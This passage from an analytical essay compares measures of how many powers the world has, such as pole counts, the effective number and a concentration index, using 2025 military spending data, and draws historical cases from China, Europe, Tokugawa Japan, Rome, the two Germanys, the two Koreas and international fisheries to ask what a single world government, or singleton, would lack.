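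A count of poles leaves out nearly every country that someone might want to move to. Whoever does the counting must also decide how powerful a country has to be to qualify as a pole, so two people with the same figures can reach different totals.

### Measures that use shares

The effective number avoids this cut-off by using every state's share of some resource. It equals one divided by the sum of the squared shares, or 1/Σ*s*². If four powers have 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the squares are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which add up to 0.30. The effective number is 3.33, so power is as concentrated as it would be among 3.33 equal powers.

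The sum of squares is the chance that the same state spent two randomly chosen dollars of the world's military spending. Ray and Singer point out in *Measuring the Concentration of Power in the International System* that researchers in other fields had arrived at the same sum. One linguist used it for the chance that two random people belong to the same language group, and economists used it to measure how far a few firms dominate an industry.

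The effective number comes from the study of elections, where Laakso and Taagepera (1979) applied it to Western Europe in *“Effective” Number of Parties*. A guide from Trinity College Dublin warns that people sometimes mistake it for the actual number of parties. The same mistake is easy to make with states. The example above still has four governments, and a refugee could in principle try all of them.

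The fourth measure is a concentration index that Singer, Bremer and Stuckey used in 1972 to test whether the distribution of power among the major powers affected how much they fought. Ray and Singer explain why they didn't simply use the sum of squares. Its lowest possible value depends on the number of states, and is 0.33 for three equal powers but 0.10 for ten. The study covered the years from 1816 to 1965, during which the number of major powers varied between five and eight, and they wanted scores that they could compare across the whole period. They therefore used

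√[(Σ*s*² − 1/*N*) / (1 − 1/*N*)],

where *N* is the number of states. This is 0 when all states are equal and 1 when one state has everything and the others have nothing. For shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, it is √[(0.30 − 0.25)/0.75], or 0.26.

Ray and Singer compare a system like this one with another in which each power has split into two equal halves. The effective number doubles from 3.33 to 6.67, but the concentration index falls only from 0.26 to 0.17, because the new states are still unequal. Someone who cares how many governments there are to choose from would probably prefer the effective number.

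Suppose there are only two powers, with shares of 99% and 1%. The count of states is two, while the effective number is 1/(0.9801 + 0.0001), or 1.02. The small power makes up half of the count but adds only 0.02 to the effective number. The dispute over the first alternative is about which of these weights to give it, and more information about the two powers would not make the measures agree.

| Shares (%) | Number of states | Effective number | Concentration index |
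|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 4 | 3.33 | 0.26 |
| 20, 20, 15, 15, 10, 10, 5, 5 | 8 | 6.67 | 0.17 |
| 50, 50 | 2 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 99, 1 | 2 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

The count and the effective number are two versions of one formula, (Σ*s*^*q*)^(1/(1 − *q*)). When *q* is 0, every share above zero counts as 1, and the formula gives the number of states. When *q* is 2, it gives the effective number. A higher *q* gives small powers less weight, so values between 0 and 2 give results between these two. When *q* is 0.5, for example, the powers with 99% and 1% count as 1.20 states.

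Taagepera and Ray vary the exponent in the concentration index in a similar way and conclude that no value is clearly preferable, which seems right for this question too. Someone who thinks that one alternative changes everything is in effect choosing an exponent of zero, and needs a reason from outside the formula for that choice.

The concentration index is also not always defined for a true singleton. Suppose a world government has conquered two hundred countries. If they still count as states, but with no power, the index is 1. If they no longer count as states, *N* is 1, and the formula divides zero by zero. The effective number is 1 in both cases, so it is a better measure for this purpose.

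In Taagepera and Ray's example of two isolated continents, each continent has one country that holds all the power, so each is completely concentrated. When the continents make contact, they become one system and the concentration falls sharply, although neither country has lost any soldiers. Under Bostrom's definition, two singletons that come within each other's reach likewise stop being singletons, even if neither has become weaker.

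### What the shares are today

The world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks military spending. The United States accounted for 33% of this, China for 12%, Russia for 6.6%, Germany for 3.9% and India for 3.2%. The squared shares of the forty biggest spenders add up to about 0.136, and four-fifths of that comes from the United States. The remaining states are too small to change the sum noticeably. The effective number, which is one divided by this sum, is therefore about 7.4.

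SIPRI also gives each country's military spending as a percentage of its economic output, based on estimates from the International Monetary Fund. These percentages imply that the United States had about 27% of world output in 2025 and China about 17%, and that the effective number was about nine. This figure is rough because SIPRI rounds its percentages.

| Resource in 2025 | What counts as one unit | Effective number |
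|---|---|---|
| Military spending | Each state | 7.4 |
| Military spending | NATO together, every other state separately | 3.1 |
| Military spending | Only the United States, China, Russia, Germany, India, Britain, France and Japan | 3.3 |
| Economic output | Each state | About 9 |

The effective number of powers depends more on whether we count states or alliances than on whether we measure soldiers or military spending. NATO's 32 members spent 55% of the world total, so treating them as one power cuts the effective number by more than half. Wayman argues in *Bipolarity and War* that researchers should distinguish how power is divided among states from how states group into alliances. He finds that wars tend to be smaller when two states hold most of the power, but that war becomes more likely when alliances cluster into two camps.

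Counting states separately usually seems the better way to count alternatives. The United States could not make France or Germany join its invasion of Iraq in 2003, and an American who dislikes his government can try to move to Canada. But the figure of 3.1 is more relevant for judging who would be left to resist an enemy that defeated NATO.

Very different distributions of power can have almost the same concentration index. For military spending across all the world's states today, the index is about 0.36, and the biggest spender has nearly three times the share of the next. Taagepera and Ray give a score of 0.365 to an imaginary system in which three powers have 32% each and two have 2% each, so no single power leads.

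Military spending has become less concentrated since 2006, when the American share was 46%. The effective number was at most 4.7 then, because the square of 0.46 is already 0.21. *American Primacy in Perspective*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2002, predicted that the United States would spend more in 2003 than the next fifteen to twenty countries combined. By 2025, the United States outspent only the next six combined.

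Part of the recent change has little to do with anyone's ability to resist the United States. The American share of world military spending fell by 4.3 percentage points in 2025. SIPRI attributes this partly to higher spending elsewhere, especially in Europe, and partly to lower American spending, mainly because the United States gave much less military aid to other countries. SIPRI counts such aid as the donor's spending, so cutting aid to Ukraine raised the effective number of powers even though it gave Ukrainians few if any new alternatives.

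Price differences between countries also distort the comparison. SIPRI converts all spending into dollars at market exchange rates, but a dollar pays for more soldiers in China or India than in the United States.

### One pole, two or many

These shares don't settle how many poles there are. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argue in *The Myth of Multipolarity* that there is still only one. They say multipolarity requires at least three roughly matched states at the top. They think no third country comes close, and the latest figures support this. Russia, in third place, spends about a fifth as much on its military as the United States.

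Brooks and Wohlforth argue against calling the world bipolar by pointing to American strengths that China can't quickly buy. They list thirteen kinds of military system, such as nuclear submarines, satellites and heavy transport planes, that let the United States dominate the open sea, the air and space. China had less than a fifth of the American level in eight of them. In 2021, China earned almost $12 billion from foreign users of its patents and other intellectual property, compared with $125 billion for the United States. Brooks found that American firms made 53% of the profits in high-tech industries and Chinese firms made 6%.

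Brooks and Wohlforth call the result "partial unipolarity" to distinguish it from the larger American lead just after the Cold War. The lead in spending has narrowed since they wrote. The United States spent 3.2 times as much as China in 2024 and 2.8 times as much in 2025.

In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), a set of replies in *Foreign Affairs*, the political scientist Joshua Shifrinson objects that poles have never had to be equals. Historians count Austria-Hungary among the great powers of 1914, although it was much weaker than the strongest state of the time. Shifrinson counts a state as a pole if it can affect the calculations of other leading states in peacetime and make a good showing against them in war. By this test, China qualifies, and India and Japan have a reasonable claim. He adds that American officials worry about meeting their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle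 East at the same time, and he thinks they would not have this worry if the United States still dominated the world alone.

Brooks and Wohlforth answer that Ukraine, Iran and North Korea would also pass this test. China, Germany and Japan would have passed it by the late Cold War, when nearly everyone agreed that there were only two poles. If every period is multipolar, calling one multipolar can't help to explain why it differs from another.

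This answer is good for comparing periods. But Shifrinson's lower bar is closer to what matters for counting alternatives, because a state can meet it by being able to defend itself, even if it can't match the leader. Ukraine is not a superpower, yet it has prevented a much larger neighbour from taking over its government.

Anne-Marie Slaughter, a former American official, thinks that the European Union should count as a pole. She puts its 2023 output at $17.8 trillion, behind the United States ($26.9 trillion) and China ($19.4 trillion) but far ahead of India and Japan. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that a pole must be able to use its resources in all areas at all times, and that the Union can't do this because its members disagree too much about foreign policy.

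Their reply depends on whether the European Union is one agency, which we would also have to decide before counting it as an alternative. The Union regulates the sale of chemicals as a single government, but each of its 27 members decides for itself whether to send troops.

Bilahari Kausikan, a former Singaporean diplomat, goes further and includes any state that controls something important. He doesn't consider Singapore a pole, but says that its port, banks and oil refineries give it an important position. He cites Japan's rescue of a Pacific trade agreement after the United States pulled out as an example of what other states can do without the strongest one.

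Drezner counts only two poles, the United States and China. He excludes Russia because a great power should be able to operate in its own neighbourhood without exorbitant costs, and the European Union and Japan because they depend too heavily on the United States for security. When *Foreign Affairs* asked a group of scholars whether the world was closer to unipolar than to bipolar or multipolar, their answers varied widely.

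The economist Danny Quah thinks all of these counts are out of date. In *The Rest of Us*, Quah (2026) uses "hyper-multipolarity" for a world in which power has spread from a few poles to many states and other actors. In the extreme version, the difference between the strongest and weakest states has become insignificant. Quah notes that the American share of world output has fallen from about half at the end of the Second World War to 26%.

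That version is hard to reconcile with the figures above or with the rest of Quah's argument. He warns that the United States can do harm with the power it once used to support the world order, and describes how it imposed tariffs on nearly 200 nations in April 2025, which Tuvalu couldn't have done.

More convincingly, Quah (2026) argues in *Redesigning International Order for a G-Minus World* that power is also divided among domains, so a country that leads in one can no longer easily turn that lead into authority in another. The United States depends on factories it doesn't control. China is central to manufacturing and trade, but lacks the alliances and financial trust to run a world order. The European Union can set standards, but can't by itself protect the system it regulates. A single effective number doesn't capture this division, because it measures one resource at a time.

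Quah also gives examples of states that managed without a powerful state's help. After the World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped working, some members set up their own arbitration system, and more than sixty now take part. This shows that they could keep part of the trading system going without American help. It is weaker evidence that they could resist the United States if it tried to stop them, which would be much harder.

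The number of poles makes little difference to the number of alternatives, which can be large even with one pole. Even Brooks and Wohlforth, who give the lowest count of poles, say that no country has ever been able to ignore all the others, or ever will be. They describe how Iraq, Serbia and North Korea defied the United States at the height of its lead. The polarity debate does matter a great deal to people who want to predict wars. *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict* (Ray and Bentley, 2010) reports that researchers had by then spent almost four decades looking for a connection between the concentration index and conflict.

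### Small states that can refuse

A state may need much less power to avoid being ruled than to rule others, and shares don't capture this either. Monteiro, in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, agrees with Brooks and Wohlforth that the United States is the only pole. When he wrote, the American navy was larger than the next seventeen ocean-going navies combined. Yet he allows that every other state with nuclear weapons might avoid defeat in a defensive war against the United States.

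Iraq shows how little conventional forces may help. In 1991 it had the world's fifth-largest army and more than 3,000 tanks. American forces drove Iraq out of Kuwait and lost 148 people in combat. A few nuclear weapons that survived the first attack would have been much harder for the United States to deal with than another thousand tanks.

Suppose a small state hides its missiles on trucks, and an attacker has a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one before it can be launched. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one missile survives is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where *n* is the number of missiles. It is 40% with ten missiles and 92% with fifty. The attacker's share of world military spending doesn't appear in this formula. Extra money might help it find more of the trucks, but having a thousand times as many missiles as the small state would not stop a surviving missile from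 destroying a city.

The small power in the example of 99% and 1% could therefore be safe from conquest, even though it barely raises the effective number. It would need to persuade the larger power that it might retaliate, and that the larger power could lose more than it would gain from conquest.

The nine states with nuclear weapons are the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each of them except the United States and China accounts for less than 7% of the world's military spending. Pakistan accounts for 0.4%, about one-eightieth of the American total, and contributes about 0.00002 to the sum of 0.136 used to calculate the effective number. Because Pakistan has nuclear weapons, a state considering an invasion would give it much more weight than this measure does.

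It is less certain whether all nine could retaliate after a surprise attack. Six of them have submarines that carry nuclear missiles, and most experts believe that Israel does too. Pakistan and North Korea rely mainly on mobile land-based launchers. Noisy submarines are also easier to find and destroy. Brooks and Wohlforth write that American sensors could track China's twelve nuclear submarines in deep water, while China could not track the 68 American ones. China also has many missiles on land, so this wouldn't leave it defenceless, but a smaller country with noisy submarines might lose its ability to retaliate.

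The chances in the example might not be independent either. If an attacker broke into the network that a government uses to send launch orders, all fifty missiles could fail together. A better way to track trucks or submarines could also reduce the number of states that can refuse, even if nobody's share of anything changed.

Britain's nuclear deterrent depends partly on the United States. Britain owns the submarines and warheads, but the missiles come from a shared stock that the United States maintains. Britain could probably use the missiles now without American permission, but it would find it much harder to keep them working for twenty years if the United States objected.

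Nuclear deterrence also works only against threats that a government would plausibly risk its own destruction to stop. Pakistan can credibly threaten to use nuclear weapons against an army marching on Islamabad, but not against the IMF, and in 2024 it raised taxes to get a loan. A nuclear-armed state may therefore be able to prevent conquest and still accept many orders from outside.

States can also refuse foreign rule without nuclear weapons. The Taliban had none, and only a tiny fraction of American resources, but they were back in power in Kabul after twenty years of war. An invader may defeat a government in a few weeks, but to rule its people it must collect taxes and police villages for as long as they resist. More than nine states could therefore make foreign rule too hard to sustain, although many of those without nuclear weapons could do so only after a long occupation.

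The number of nuclear-armed states also depends partly on the strongest state. Brooks and Wohlforth argue in their reply that many more states would have nuclear weapons if the United States had not used its power to shape the world, and American protection has given allies less reason to build their own. Shifrinson describes Japan as having a latent nuclear capability, meaning that it could build nuclear weapons if it chose to. If Japan, South Korea and Poland stopped trusting the United States and built their own, the number of nuclear-armed states would rise from nine to twelve, while the effective number for military spending might hardly change.

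## What does history show about having rivals and having none?

The best evidence of how governments would behave if there were fewer alternatives comes from empires that held most of their region, countries that shut out foreigners, and dictatorships with one much richer neighbour. We can't learn this by counting today's alternatives.

### Unified China and divided Europe

Western Europe is about as large as China proper, the farming region south of the Great Wall, but it has been united far less often. In *Unified China and Divided Europe*, Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018) count 1,008 years between AD 0 and 1800 in which a single authority ruled China. Europe had 37 states in AD 600 and 114 by 1300, and after Rome no empire united a large part of it for more than a few decades.

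They attribute the difference mainly to where each region's enemies came from. Before 1800, every major invasion of China came from the north, where mounted nomads lived on the Eurasian steppe. Europe's enemies were less dangerous but came from several sides, including Vikings from the north, Arabs from the south and Magyars from the east.

In the model, a region is a line with people spread evenly along it. Invaders attack one end or both, and do less damage further inland. Each ruler chooses a capital and pays for an army, which gets weaker with distance from the capital. If the armies protect too few people, there is a revolution. When a strong enemy attacks one end, a small state there might go bankrupt defending itself, while an empire can draw on taxes from the whole line. When weaker enemies attack both ends, an empire has to defend two distant frontiers from one capital, and two states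 may defend them for less.

In this model, a ruler with no rivals spends nothing on an army if there are no invaders, whereas two rulers would waste money arming against each other. If the threat of invasion is serious, the sole ruler protects only as many people as he must to avoid a revolution. Two rulers protect at least as many and often more, because they have already built large armies to take land from each other. The sole ruler may also find it cheaper to cut taxes than to defend everybody, while rulers with large armies may not need to cut taxes.

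Ko and colleagues tested their explanation of Chinese unity on 203 decades of history. An extra nomad attack was associated with a slightly lower chance that China was unified in the same decade, but a higher chance in the next. In the long run, each extra attack per decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher chance of unity. These results help explain why China unified but provide little evidence about the effects of unity, which Ko and colleagues study by comparing China and Europe directly. The first row of the table uses data collected by Yuhua Wang and Mark Dincecco, which Wang describes in Broadstreet's *Why War Didn't Make the Chinese State*. The other rows come from Ko and colleagues.

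| | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sovereign states, 1000–1799 | 1.5 | Nearly 85 |
| Taxes per head in 1750, in grams of silver | 11.8 | 58.0 |
| Wars before 1750 with over five million estimated deaths | 5 | 2 |

The tax figures are the opposite of what the models of competing sellers would suggest, since a monopolist in those models charges the most. Europeans paid about five times as much as the Chinese did. The likely reason is that the sellers compete by offering customers a better deal, while European kings mostly competed by conquering each other's land, and their subjects paid for the armies. (The figures leave out unofficial fees in China and feudal dues and church tithes in Europe, so the real gap is uncertain.)

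But China's crises were very severe when they came. Ko and colleagues cite an estimate that China's population fell by about 30 million, or roughly a third, between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol invasions. It may have fallen by up to another quarter when the Mongol dynasty collapsed in the next century. After Rome fell, the Black Death caused Europe's only continent-wide population collapse.

This seems to support Bostrom's worry about having all the eggs in one basket. But China had both fewer governments and worse enemies than Europe, and either could explain its disasters. The population figures help to distinguish these explanations. The two regions' populations were about equally unstable before AD 400, when empires ruled both, and from 400 to 600, when both were divided. The difference appeared only later, although China had been just as close to the steppe throughout. This suggests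 that unity was a cause, but the estimates are often a century or two apart, so there are very few for those early periods.

### Did division make Europe rich?

Historian Walter Scheidel's *Escape from Rome* (2019) makes a larger claim for division. He measures how close a region was to having one ruler by the share of its people who lived under its largest power. Rome ruled more than 80% of Europeans, and no later power ruled more than about 20%. He counts people because land area can be misleading. In 1815, Russia had half of Europe's land but only a quarter of its people, which is still a little above his 20% figure.

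Scheidel argues that the most important precondition for the Industrial Revolution was that no empire on Rome's scale ever arose in Europe again. He examines seven moments between the sixth century and Napoleon when someone might have built one, and concludes that no small change to events would have let that person succeed. He also argues that the other proposed causes of Europe's growth he considers, such as overseas trade, a scientific culture and constant military competition, each depended on the absence of such an empire.

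Exploration is a good example. In the early fifteenth century, the Ming emperors sent huge fleets across the Indian Ocean, then stopped when opinion at court changed. According to Koyama's *Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions* (2021), Scheidel sees this as typical of how a monopolist makes decisions. In Europe, by contrast, Columbus could try Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down, and Spain paid for his voyage after hesitating for years. But this competition among European kings was a catastrophe for the people of the Americas.

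Koyama finds the argument fairly persuasive, but says nobody yet knows "how much it mattered", or where division was critical and where it was only one cause among many. In *The Great Escape*, Turchin (2020) says this kind of what-if history needs an explicit mathematical model. He also thinks the contrast between Europe and China is less stark than people usually claim, because Charlemagne's empire was comparable in size to Chinese ones, and China was divided for about three centuries after the Han dynasty fell.

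According to Cox (2017), in *Political Institutions, Economic Liberty, and the Great Divergence*, more hostile critics blame division for over-taxation, free riding and endemic warfare, among other problems. Two of these critics, Jean-Laurent Rosenthal and Bin Wong, accept that war pushed European manufacturing into towns and towards methods that used more capital. But they think the Chinese empire offered better conditions for trade while it was stable. On this view, Europe's eventual success was partly a by-product of wars that made people poorer at the time.

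European states were often at war in the early modern period. The historian Philip Hoffman, quoted by Broadstreet, estimates that England was at war with other states in 53% of all years, and France in 52%. Cassidy, Dincecco and Onorato (2016), in *The Economic Legacy of Warfare*, mapped more than 600 conflicts in Europe from this period. They found that regions with more fighting tended to be more developed later, and argue that this was because country people had moved behind city walls for safety. This is hard to count as a benefit of having many governments to choose from, since these people were fleeing the governments' armies.

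Unity didn't bring China peace, either. By Hoffman's count, early modern China was at war in 56% of years, slightly more than England. Because China was as big as western Europe, it would be fairer to count the years in which any two European states were fighting, which was probably nearly all of them. But more than 65% of China's conflicts between 1000 and 1799 were rebellions and civil wars. A world government would by definition have no wars between states, but the Chinese record suggests it could still have many internal ones.

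Dincecco and Wang (2017) point out in *Violent Conflict and Political Development over the Long Run* that fighting was common in both China and Europe, yet representative government flourished only in Europe. A plausible reason is that a European lord or merchant who disliked the king's terms could take his money and support to another king, while a Chinese landowner usually had no other ruler to turn to. If so, the threat of leaving did more than war to bring Europeans representative government.

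The timing suggests that political division alone was not enough to put Europe ahead. The western Roman Empire ended in the fifth century, the Industrial Revolution began in the eighteenth, and for much of the time between, China had the most advanced technology. Lagerloef (2014), in *Population, technology and fragmentation*, notes that technological leaders used to be empires, and offers a model in which unity and division both have advantages. A large unified population can share every invention, while rivals waste resources on armies but have more reason to invest in new technology. Which effect is stronger can change over time. Cox thinks division helped when combined with self-governing cities and parliaments. He finds that the growth of different cities became linked only in western Europe and only after 1200, and that the links were strongest where there were both many states and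 strong parliaments.

Turchin mentions a comparison within China, which holds more things constant. Gunpowder weapons developed rapidly when the country was divided and stagnated when it was unified. This is good evidence that rivals drive innovation in weapons, but people in a singleton would suffer little from outdated weapons because their ruler would have no rivals to fight. Stagnation in medicine would matter more, and the gunpowder evidence doesn't show whether that would happen.

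### Societies that were nearly alone

Unlike China, which always had nomads on its border, Tokugawa Japan was surrounded by sea, and it deliberately kept foreigners away. From the 1630s, its military rulers, the shoguns, forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and limited trade with Europe to the Dutch, whom they confined to a small artificial island at Nagasaki. Around 260 lords governed their own domains, but most had to spend every other year in the shogun's capital, Edo, and leave their families there as hostages. The arrangement was a little like a world federation whose provinces differ but whose central government keeps them under tight control.

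Japan avoided the kind of decay that some opponents of world government expect of a government without rivals. After the shogunate crushed a rebellion in 1638, the country went more than two centuries without a major war. Edo grew to about a million people, and merchants in Osaka traded rice futures. But Japan's population hardly grew between the 1720s and the 1840s, and the country suffered several terrible famines. Japanese armies were among the world's heaviest users of guns around 1600, but they still relied mostly on matchlocks in the early 1850s.

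American warships arrived in Japan in 1853. Within five years Japan had signed trade treaties with five Western powers, and within fifteen the shogunate had fallen. Its main opponents, the domains of Satsuma and Choshu, had fought Western warships in the 1860s and learned how badly outgunned they were. The new government abolished the domains and introduced conscription. By 1895 it had defeated China in a war and taken Taiwan. Foreign pressure made Japan's government much more capable and more dangerous to its neighbours.

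It's harder to say what would have happened if nobody had come. The shogunate was already short of money, and a former police official had led a revolt in Osaka during a famine in 1837. Satsuma and Choshu might still have overthrown it eventually. But they would have had much less reason to build a modern army and navy afterwards, and perhaps less reason to abolish their own domains.

Japan was also only partly isolated. The Dutch gave the shogunate regular reports on world affairs, and Japanese doctors published a translation of a Dutch anatomy book in 1774. In 1842, after learning that Britain had defeated China in the Opium War, the shogunate withdrew its order to drive off foreign ships by force. Japan's rulers could change their policy in response to what happened in other countries, whereas a singleton's rulers would have no other countries to observe.

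The heart of the Roman Empire is another candidate. For more than 250 years before about AD 170, no foreign army seriously threatened Italy, so most Italians probably had little reason to worry about foreigners. According to Koyama's figures, Rome had been at war in 291 of the 310 years from 410 to 101 BC, and the share of the population in the army fell from more than 5% in 225 BC to 0.6% by AD 100.

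The Roman historian Sallust thought that losing a rival had ruined Roman politics. In his view, fear of Carthage had made Romans cooperate, and they turned on each other after destroying it in 146 BC. The timing fits quite well. A group of senators and their supporters killed the reformer Tiberius Gracchus thirteen years later, and a century of intermittent civil conflict ended with one man in charge. But Rome still had dangerous enemies during that century. Some generals also had soldiers who were more loyal to them than to the state, which explains the civil wars at least as well as the absence of Carthage does.

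When serious outside threats returned, they didn't improve Roman government as they had improved Japan's. Ko and colleagues describe how emperors spent less and less time in Rome and set up new capitals nearer the frontiers. Under pressure from Persians and Germanic peoples, the empire split into three for more than a decade in the third century. The emperors who reunited it paid for larger armies with heavier taxes. The western empire eventually fell, and its economy collapsed with it.

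The best case to study would be a large modern democracy that had spent a century without close rivals. Tokugawa Japan and imperial Rome instead had hereditary or military rulers, and most of their people were farmers who couldn't read. Their experience is most relevant to how long an autocracy without close rivals can last, and least relevant to whether a democratic world government would stay democratic.

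### One richer neighbour

East Germany shows how much having even one other country to move to can matter. West Germany treated East Germans as its own citizens, shared their language, and was richer and freer. By August 1961 the number of people who had left equaled roughly a sixth of the East German population, and about half of them were under 25. More than 30,000 left in July alone.

The East German government responded to people leaving by closing the border in Berlin on 13 August 1961, rather than by treating them better. At least 140 people died at the Wall over the next 28 years. West Germany was as free in 1970 as it had been before the Wall, and richer, but it had become a far less useful alternative because very few East Germans of working age could get there.

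In September 1989, a third country, Hungary, reopened the way out by letting East Germans cross its border into Austria, and tens of thousands did so within weeks. About 344,000 East Germans moved west that year. The departures also encouraged people who stayed to protest. In Leipzig, some demonstrators chanted that they wanted to leave and others that they were staying, and on 9 October about 70,000 people marched while the security forces stood by. The Wall opened a month later, and East Germany ceased to exist less than a year after that.

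West Germany had been next door for forty years, but it was decisive in bringing down the East German regime only once Hungary was willing to let people through and the Soviet Union was unwilling to rescue the government. When East German workers rebelled in June 1953, Soviet tanks stopped them. In 1989 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, kept his troops in their barracks.

South Korea has at least as much to offer North Koreans as West Germany had to offer East Germans. It treats them as its own citizens, and most estimates put its income per head at more than twenty times the North's. Yet only about 34,000 North Koreans, out of a population of about 26 million, have settled there since the Korean War. That is roughly 0.13%, a smaller share than East Germany lost in July 1961 alone.

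The border between the two Koreas is mined and heavily guarded, so most people who escape go through China, which sends back many of those it catches. China is also North Korea's main trading partner and doesn't want the government to collapse. With China's help, the regime survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, while South Koreans had plenty to eat. In 2020 the regime made watching South Korean television punishable by years of forced labour, so its leaders evidently still consider the South's example dangerous. That fits Caplan's dilemma, but the regime has contained the threat for more than seventy years.

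The two dictatorships differed in several other ways. North Korea has nuclear weapons, while East Germany had none of its own. East Germany's government depended on hundreds of thousands of Soviet troops, while North Korea's has had no foreign garrison since the Chinese left in 1958. With only two cases, we can't tell how much each difference mattered. In both cases, other countries largely decided whether people could get to the alternative next door. A world with exactly two governments would have no third country to let people through, as Hungary did, or to send them back, as China does.

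### From none to one, and from few to many

None of these cases compares a government that had no outsiders with one that had exactly one outsider. Most of the evidence on Europe and China is about having few rivals or many. We can see this by converting Scheidel's population shares into the effective number of powers. If one power has 80% of the people, the effective number is at most about 1.6, and if no power has more than 20%, it is at least 5. So the fall of Rome took Europe from the equivalent of fewer than two equal-sized powers to five or more, which isn't direct evidence about the effect of going from no outsiders to one.

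This evidence also doesn't show that more alternatives are always better. According to Doucette (2024), the Holy Roman Empire, which covered much of central Europe, was about as fragmented as other European states until the emperor Frederick II died in 1250, and then diverged from them. It eventually contained hundreds of small territories, but the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, which had one government. Koyama observes that the city-states of ancient Greece and medieval Italy were prosperous but increasingly couldn't afford to defend themselves against larger neighbours. He thinks Europe was unusual in having many medium-sized states. Southern India and Southeast Asia, which Turchin lists among the regions without recurring large empires, didn't industrialize first either. This is consistent with Scheidel's view that division is a precondition and not a guarantee, and it means that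 adding many governments to a region could bring very little benefit.

Japan is the closest case to a country going from no rivals to one. Four American ships were enough to start the crisis that ended the shogunate. But Japan's rulers were also thinking about Britain, which had just beaten China, and Russia, whose ships arrived a few weeks after the American ones. They might have resisted longer if the United States had been the only other country in the world.

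The evidence from isolated societies also suffers from selection bias. The best-known ones lost their isolation when outsiders reached them, so outsiders are bound to look decisive. If the Americas and Europe had been uninhabited, the shogunate might have lasted another three centuries, reformed itself, or collapsed into civil war, and we have no comparable society from which to judge which was most likely.

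The record therefore doesn't settle whether the first alternative matters more than any later one, but it does count against the stronger claim that one good alternative is enough. Seoul is only about fifty kilometres from the North Korean border, yet almost nobody from North Korea has been able to move there.

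## What can today's world tell us about a future singleton?

Few societies have had no outsiders, so people mostly base forecasts about a singleton on things they can observe today, such as states, companies and treaties. Such a forecast can survive the objection about alternatives if the cause of the observed result could also exist under a singleton. If Canada manages its forests well because of how its law assigns logging rights, a world government could copy that law. But if Canada does so because foreign buyers refuse badly managed timber, a world government would lack that pressure because it would have no foreign buyers.

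### From national governments to a world government

Stuart Armstrong's LessWrong post *Singleton* took today's developed democracies as the standard for an acceptable world government. He expects such a government to reduce the risk from nuclear war, pandemics and dangerous technologies. A commenter asks why, since present governments have to deal with secession, revolution, ethnic violence and terrorism, and even rich democracies mishandle earthquakes along known fault lines. The commenter expects a world government to have all the same problems. Wars between states would end, but conflicts between interest groups within one state would probably replace them.

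Armstrong answers by comparing fishing with forestry. Many countries look after their forests quite well, while overfishing has done extreme damage. He thinks the main difference is that fishing requires international cooperation. A reply in the same thread points out that a government can also divide a forest into plots and make a single company responsible for replanting each one, which it can't do with fish. The reply suggests looking at fish that live entirely within one country's waters, to see whether they do better.

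Economists have made roughly this comparison. *The Tragedy of the Commons in International Fisheries* (McWhinnie, 2007) starts from a model in which each country chooses how much to fish, knowing that others may catch whatever it leaves. Suppose a stock would grow to 100 units if nobody fished, and fishing stops being profitable when the stock falls to 20. If *n* identical countries share the stock and value future profits as much as present ones, the stock settles at (100 + 20*n*)/(*n* + 1). That is 60 with one country, 46.7 with two and 33.3 with five. These numbers match the prices in Cournot's model because the mathematics is the same. But customers gain when a second seller brings the price down from 60 to 46.7, whereas nobody gains when a second country's fishing reduces the stock by the same amount. Two countries together earn 89% of what one would earn alone, and five earn 56%.

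McWhinnie then tested the prediction on 208 stocks, each caught in the waters of between one and 28 countries, using data from 1994 and 2002. After adjusting for factors such as the price of the fish and how fast it reproduces, McWhinnie found that stocks in more countries' waters were more likely to be fully exploited, overexploited or depleted. The raw averages don't show this clearly. In 1994, overexploited stocks were in the waters of 12.0 countries on average, moderately exploited ones 11.6, and depleted ones only 7.6. The result therefore depends on McWhinnie having adjusted for the right factors. Salenius (2021), in *Essays on International Fisheries Management*, found a similar association in almost 1,300 shared stocks.

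However, a shared fish stock can still be fished sustainably. Down To Earth's *UNOC3* reports that 87% of the stocks of tuna and similar fish assessed by the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) are sustainable, compared with 64.5% of all stocks. Manuel Barange, who runs the FAO's fisheries division, credits regional management for tuna's higher figure. Salenius found only tentative evidence that regional fishery organizations help, and the effect differed between them. The overall figure fell to 62.4% in the FAO's next report, according to Mongabay's *Aquatic animal and terrestrial meat trades now almost on par* (2026). Barange considers insufficient management a bigger problem than illegal fishing.

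One government can also ruin a fishery by itself. Canada took control of most of the cod grounds off Newfoundland in 1977 and had to close the fishery in 1992 because so few cod were left. The Northeast Pacific has the highest regional sustainability figure in Wyke (2025), at 92.7%, and the United States and Canada control most of its coastal waters. But both countries are rich and employ many fisheries scientists, so having few governments may not be the main reason for the high figure.

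Armstrong's argument holds in a limited form. A singleton would lack one important reason to overfish, since no other government could take the fish it left. The objection about alternatives has little force here, because the outsiders a singleton would lack are the rival fleets that caused the overfishing. But this shows only that a singleton could manage fisheries better, and its provinces might still fight over the catch. For years, ministers from the European Union's member states often set shared quotas above what scientists advised, because each minister wanted more fish for his own country's boats. This closely resembles the interest-group conflict that the commenter predicts.

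The commenter's claim that a world government would keep every internal problem is also too strong, because outsiders contribute to many of these problems. Angola's civil war lasted from 1975 to 2002, and for much of that time Cuba and the Soviet Union supported one side while South Africa and the United States supported the other. Rebels in a singleton would have no foreign government to send them weapons.

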